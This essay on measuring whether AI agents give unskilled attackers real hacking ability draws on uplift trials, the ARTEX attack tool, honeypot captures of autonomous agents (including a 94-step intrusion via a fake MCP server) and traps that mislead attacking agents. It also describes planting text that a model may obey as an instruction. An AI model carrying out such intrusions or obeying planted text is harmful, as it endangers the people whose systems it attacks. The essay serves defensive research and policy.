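Repeated trials can reveal a trend only if the tasks, the type of participant and the scoring stay the same. But fixed tasks become too easy, and once everyone gets full marks, the results can't show further improvement. After an agent solved every exercise from RAND's trial, Sperisen and colleagues warned that tests of this kind may be approaching saturation.

Testers could prepare harder tasks in advance and keep them secret. For at least one round, participants would attempt both the old and new tasks. If 90% solved the old tasks and 5% solved the new ones, testers could continue the series with the new set and still know roughly how the two sets compare.

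Tests of agents should include both untrained people and experts, because the indicator is the gap between their success rates. If 60% of experts and 10% of novices completed an attack with a chatbot, but 90% and 85% completed it with an agent, the gap would shrink from 50 percentage points to five. RAND's retest couldn't measure this gap because the researchers ran the agent themselves.

Without defenders, such a test may raise the alarm too soon. If defenders take part, each round would need the same team, or at least the same written rules, because a stronger defence could otherwise hide an improvement by the novices.

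Unlike most of these indicators, the open-weight gap gives an approximate date. If a closed model gains an ability in January and the gap is four to seven months, a downloadable model should have it between May and August. But that date matters for everyone, not only novices.

The date when a downloadable model first passes a fixed test, such as AISI's 32-step network, would be a better warning than the gap between open-weight models and the best closed models. That gap would shrink if the closed models stopped improving, even if open-weight models were improving no faster than before.

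### Packaging and criminal markets

The useful measure of packaging is what the user still has to supply. A translation, a simpler installer or a help service matters more for novices than another hacking technique does, because experts could have managed without those aids.

Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, dates ARTEX's release to July 2026, about two months before its first known use in attacks. After its developer withdrew it, the FBI found both free copies and a paid edition in use, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). People who pay for a tool they could get for free may want something easier to use, which would suggest they are less skilled, or they may want features that the free version lacks.

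Although visible installations are easy to count, the totals are hard to interpret. *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) reports that Censys found exposed copies on 1,465 machines. But many were on rented hosting set up from templates, according to *Artex AI attack consoles* (Alum, 2026), so one customer or hosting company could account for a lot of them. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* adds that at least a tenth were running alongside other malicious tools, but the purpose of the rest is less clear.

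The owner of a machine may not know the tool is there. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes an attacker who ran Strix, another AI hacking agent, on a hijacked server. A falling count would also be ambiguous, because users may have learned to hide their control panels.

A novice may also not need a special package. Sperisen and colleagues point out that unskilled attackers used to depend on better programmers for malicious code, even to exploit flaws that were already public. Claude Code can now write and run such code on request. An update to a general-purpose coding agent could therefore help novices more than a new hacking tool would, and people watching criminal products would not notice it.

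Forum questions could reveal the shift if researchers read what beginners ask instead of counting how often they mention AI. In the CrimeBB study, many beginners couldn't get AI-written code to work. If they stopped asking about code and started asking how to sell stolen data, that would suggest agents had solved the coding problem and selling the data was now the obstacle. Researchers would need to sample the same forums in the same way each time. Prices for AI accounts are less informative because they also depend on supply and on demand from experts.

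### Banned accounts

AI developers can see how far into an attack their customers ask for help. Few of the accounts that Anthropic banned had used Claude for lateral movement, a step that had held back many LockBit affiliates. Murray and colleagues estimated that AI helped more with getting into a system, running malicious code there and causing the final damage than with lateral movement.

A rise in requests for lateral movement from the least skilled users would be a strong warning, especially if the model's answers worked. For example, the share of low-skill accounts making such requests might rise from 2.5% (5 of 200) in one half-year to 12% (30 of 250) in the next. Developers would have to publish skill and attack stage together, because separate totals can't show whether the unskilled accounts were the ones that reached the later stages.

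Vehent points out that bans don't work against attackers who run open-weight models themselves, so the number of bans could fall while misuse grows.

Experts leaving a hosted model could also look like the shift. Suppose 100 novices and 100 experts misuse a hosted model, and then 60 of the experts switch to running their own models. The novices' share rises from 50% to 71%, although no new novices have joined. Developers should therefore report the number of accounts at each skill level as well as the percentages.

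### Agents at honeypots

Honeypots can record attackers whom AI developers can't see. Researchers can try to recognise an AI agent by measuring how quickly it reacts to something unfamiliar, or by planting text that a language model might treat as an instruction but an ordinary program would ignore. Neither method is certain, because a developer can train a model to disregard planted instructions, and a simple script can react very fast.

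Amazon published the most detailed case on 3 December 2026. It had disguised a honeypot as a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. The server offered fake tools that appeared to provide cloud credentials and run commands. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a visitor chose the credential tool 348 milliseconds after reading the descriptions and was testing the fake credentials within ten seconds.

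The visitor took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. It tried five ways of removing the decoy data, switching when one failed. Antipov (2026), in *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации*, adds that about a quarter of the actions came less than half a second apart, while the longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, coincided with changes of tactic.

Amazon had "moderate confidence" that this was an autonomous agent. A person would have needed longer to understand the tools, and a fixed script wouldn't normally know how to use tools that Amazon had invented. Amazon acknowledged that a carefully written script could have been as fast. Such a script could search each description for the word "credentials" and choose the matching tool. The changes of approach are therefore better evidence of an agent than the 348 milliseconds.

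The case provides little information about the person running the agent, because either an expert or a novice could have started it with a one-line goal, and an error-free session would look the same for both.

Amazon's larger figures count attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software. According to Faisal, these rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third, while attempts against other technologies grew by about 80%. Many of the attempts on AI software may have come from ordinary scanning programs, and the growth doesn't show how many attackers were using AI, let alone how many were novices.

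A smaller experiment shows that activity can be a poor measure of the number of attackers. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* describes another fake MCP server, which ran from May to July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached it and 596 used its protocol, but only 24 exploited it. Requests to use its tools rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July. Several of the 24 sources may also belong to the same person, since hrbrmstr's thief used six machines.

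A honeypot that poses as an unprotected AI model could provide more useful evidence, because attackers who try to use it reveal the instructions they give the model. One of Amazon's decoys recorded somebody directing a team of agents to guess passwords and look for flaws. If many operators sent such instructions, researchers could compare how specific the instructions were and how often each operator had to step in. A growing number of unrelated operators who supplied only a goal would be better evidence that new attackers are getting started than millions of connection attempts.

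State groups would also appear in this traffic. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that they are adopting the same kinds of framework as criminals.

### What the operator does when the agent fails

An expert and a novice using AI may look alike until the AI's plan fails. AWS presented the FortiGate campaign as an example of AI letting "even unsophisticated threat actors" attack at scale. The best evidence of the attacker's limited skill was their failure to adapt when the plan didn't work.

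Defenders could create such failures deliberately. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* tested six models by running a modified copy of ARTEX in a replica of a company's cloud systems, starting with limited access. Without traps, the agents reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs. With nine traps designed to mislead AI agents, the agents reached an objective in only 11 of 59 runs.

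| Model | Runs that reached an objective despite the traps |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 5 of 9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 10 |

The agents also touched at least one decoy in all 59 runs, and for five of the six models the median time to the first touch was under five minutes. Tracebit sells decoys and designed the environment, so decoys may work less well in real networks. The ranking of the models is uncertain because each had about ten runs.

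The same traps could help investigators measure operators' skill, which the test didn't do, by showing what share of operators correct a stuck agent. If that share fell from 60% one year to 20% the next, attackers would probably have become less skilled on average.

Scaling could produce the same change. An expert who runs 50 campaigns at once may ignore one that gets stuck, because checking it isn't worth the time. Investigators would get a fairer comparison from attacks on valuable targets, where an expert has a reason to intervene. They would also have to find cases in the same way each year.

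### Exploitation times, victims and arrests

Exploitation can speed up without any change in novices' abilities. Mandiant's reported average time between the release of a fix and the first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, then to five days in 2023. AI probably did not cause this drop, since the models AISI tested in late 2023 could rarely complete even apprentice-level tasks.

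Amazon's honeypots show a more recent acceleration. In 2024, the median time before someone tried to exploit a new AI decoy was 19.5 hours. By 2026 it had fallen to 107 minutes, and the fastest attacker took 87 seconds, according to Faisal. However, these times are counted from when Amazon switches on the decoy, so they don't measure how soon attackers begin using a new flaw. A scanner looking for a flaw disclosed two years earlier could still find the machine within minutes.

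The time between first and mass exploitation of a flaw is closer to the lag between experts and novices. In an invented example, a few attackers begin using a flaw ten days after disclosure, and mass attacks begin after 70 days. For a later flaw, the figures are two days and 12. The first attack comes eight days sooner, but the time the exploit takes to spread falls by 50 days, from 60 to ten.

This measurement still needs a count of operators, because one group with agents can attack thousands of systems in a day. Investigators may also not learn of the first use until long afterwards, as happened with the flaws Bilge and Dumitras studied, and the lag would then look far too short.

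Victim size is also an ambiguous indicator. Murray and colleagues use "target uplift" for an increased ability to attack larger, more valuable or better defended victims. Novices should mostly reach small organisations with poor defences, so a growing share of small victims might mean that novices are arriving. It might also mean that experts are attacking more small victims, because agents make these attacks more profitable by saving experts days of work on each one.

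Reporting makes this harder to see, because small victims are less likely to appear in response firms' records, as with LockBit's lite panel.

Arrests come too late to give warning, but they can provide better evidence of skill than most other sources. Police can examine a suspect's training, messages and earlier attempts, which may establish what the suspect could do without AI. Researchers could use these cases to check whether investigators had judged the attacker's skill correctly before the arrest. But people who get caught are not a fair sample of all attackers.

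### Would these indicators have worked in the past?

In the next table, "yes" means that the measurement would have changed before the tool became widely used. This is an easier standard than predicting use by novices, because nobody knows when large numbers of novices began using Metasploit or whether many have succeeded with ARTEX.

| Indicator | Metasploit | Exploit kits | Ransomware services | ARTEX |
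|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice trials | Record too thin | Record too thin | Record too thin | No, RAND's trial of 2025 chatbots found no clear effect |
| Agents run by untrained people | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Partly, RAND's retest came out in June 2026 |
| Open-weight gap | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes, but for experts and novices alike |
| Packaging | Yes, but novice use is undated | Yes | Yes for sign-ups, less so for successful attacks | Yes, by about two months |
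| Forum questions and prices | Record too thin | Probably, from advertised prices | Yes, from recruitment advertisements | No clear warning by July |
| Banned accounts | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Partly, but many attackers used open-weight models |
| Honeypots | Record too thin | Record too thin | Record too thin | No, published captures began after the first attacks |
| Operator who can't fix the tool | Record too thin | Record too thin | No, visible mainly after the 2025 leak | Yes, in the FortiGate case |
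| Exploitation time | Record too thin | Probably not, since customers reused old exploits | Record too thin | No, many attacks used weak passwords and old flaws |
| Victim size | Record too thin | Record too thin | Misleading, since victims got larger as operators became choosier | Record too thin |
| Arrests | Record too thin | No | No | No |

Packaging has the best track record of the indicators, partly because it is the easiest to find in old sources. Advertisements and software releases survive, but in 2003 nobody was testing a sample of beginners each year to see what they could do.

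Using packaging as an indicator would also have produced false alarms. WormGPT and the other criminal chatbots of 2023 had simple interfaces, required little skill and were widely publicized, yet the CrimeBB researchers found no significant evidence that beginners succeeded with them. Metasploit, Blackhole, LockBit and ARTEX all became famous because they worked, so anyone who looks only at those four will overestimate how well packaging predicts attacks.

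Researchers could give each new package to untrained people and see whether they can complete an attack on a practice network. A quick test like this would have helped distinguish WormGPT from ARTEX. Researchers would use packaging to decide what to test and when, and the results would show whether the product replaced skill. For ARTEX, they would have had about two months to recruit participants, run the test and publish the results.

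### Who could combine the data

No organisation sees every part of an attack, but a few see several parts. Google Threat Intelligence Group combines evidence from Mandiant's investigations, misuse of Gemini and its own research. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Amazon runs a large cloud business and a global network of honeypots.

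Aguirre and colleagues propose that governments require AI developers to report how much their models could help attackers. They also want researchers to agree on standard tests of uplift, which would make those reports comparable. Finally, they propose that AI developers and security companies build a widely accessible database that links misuse of AI to malicious activity elsewhere.

Such a database could connect a banned account to an intrusion. The developer might know that a user couldn't understand an error message, and a security company might know that the same person broke into three networks. They could identify this person as a successful novice only by combining what they know.

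To measure the shift, each entry would need to record the attacker's apparent skill, the evidence for that judgement, who controlled the important decisions, the stage the attack reached and whether it succeeded. Ordinary threat sharing is meant to help organisations protect themselves. AWS, for example, already warns customers and other organisations it thinks attackers may target. A list of malicious internet addresses can help them block an attack without revealing anything about the attacker's training.

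Existing reporting laws also focus on the victim. The European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022 requires important organisations to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. An American law passed the same year directs a government agency to write rules requiring critical infrastructure companies to report incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

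These duties could supply dates, methods and victim sizes, but victims usually can't judge an attacker's skill, so a compulsory question about it would mostly produce guesses. Victims could instead preserve any agent logs they find and let trained investigators assess them.

### How developers' thresholds treat novices

AI developers use safety frameworks to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. In their 2025 frameworks, the three largest American developers paid more attention to novices in biology than in hacking.

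| Developer | Cyber threshold in the 2025 framework | Does it separate novices from experts? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model that can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting important flaws | No |
| Google DeepMind | A model that helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe harm | No |
| Anthropic | No formal threshold, but a commitment to keep investigating cyber capabilities | No |

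OpenAI's biological threshold referred to novices, and Anthropic's referred to people with basic technical backgrounds. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, included a cyber threshold for enabling an amateur to carry out severe attacks, but the later version dropped the reference to amateurs.

Thresholds based on a model's abilities have some advantages. Developers can test whether a model has crossed one without recruiting hundreds of people, and an agent that can complete an attack alone is dangerous whoever starts it. A threshold that mentioned only novices could also miss a model that made state hackers much more effective.

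A developer could announce that a model had crossed OpenAI's threshold without knowing whether a novice could use it to carry out an attack. The same model might need expert guidance in January and none in June, after someone built a better framework around it. Developers could keep their existing thresholds and also report separate results for novices and experts tested on the same targets. They would have to repeat the tests when a new framework appeared, even if the model had not changed.

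### Privacy, secrecy and commercial interest

People's conversations with an AI model can contain medical details, business secrets or the names of a security tester's clients. Grading users by skill and suspected intent would also produce mistakes, and a student labelled as a criminal might never find out. Developers could share monthly counts instead of conversations and let only a small group of investigators examine individual cases. A count can still identify someone if its category contains only one or two accounts.

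Publishing the evidence may also help attackers. They can use a detailed account of a honeypot to recognise it, and a table of failed attacks to see which problems to work on. Police may need to keep a case secret until they make an arrest. Researchers could leave out technical details and still publish the number of operators, their estimated skill and how far they got.

Commercial incentives are harder to deal with. A developer that tests its models thoroughly may report more uplift than a competitor that does little testing. Companies that release open-weight models often have no usage records to share, so their models could appear to cause less misuse. Security companies benefit when customers fear unskilled attackers with powerful tools. Mandatory reporting would reduce the disadvantage of reporting honestly only if an independent body, such as AISI, repeated some of the tests and checked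 how companies classified attackers.

Delaying publication would ease many of the concerns about secrecy, but it would also use up the warning time. The first known attacks using ARTEX came about two months after its release, so a quarterly report with a three-month delay could have described the tool only after attackers had begun using it.
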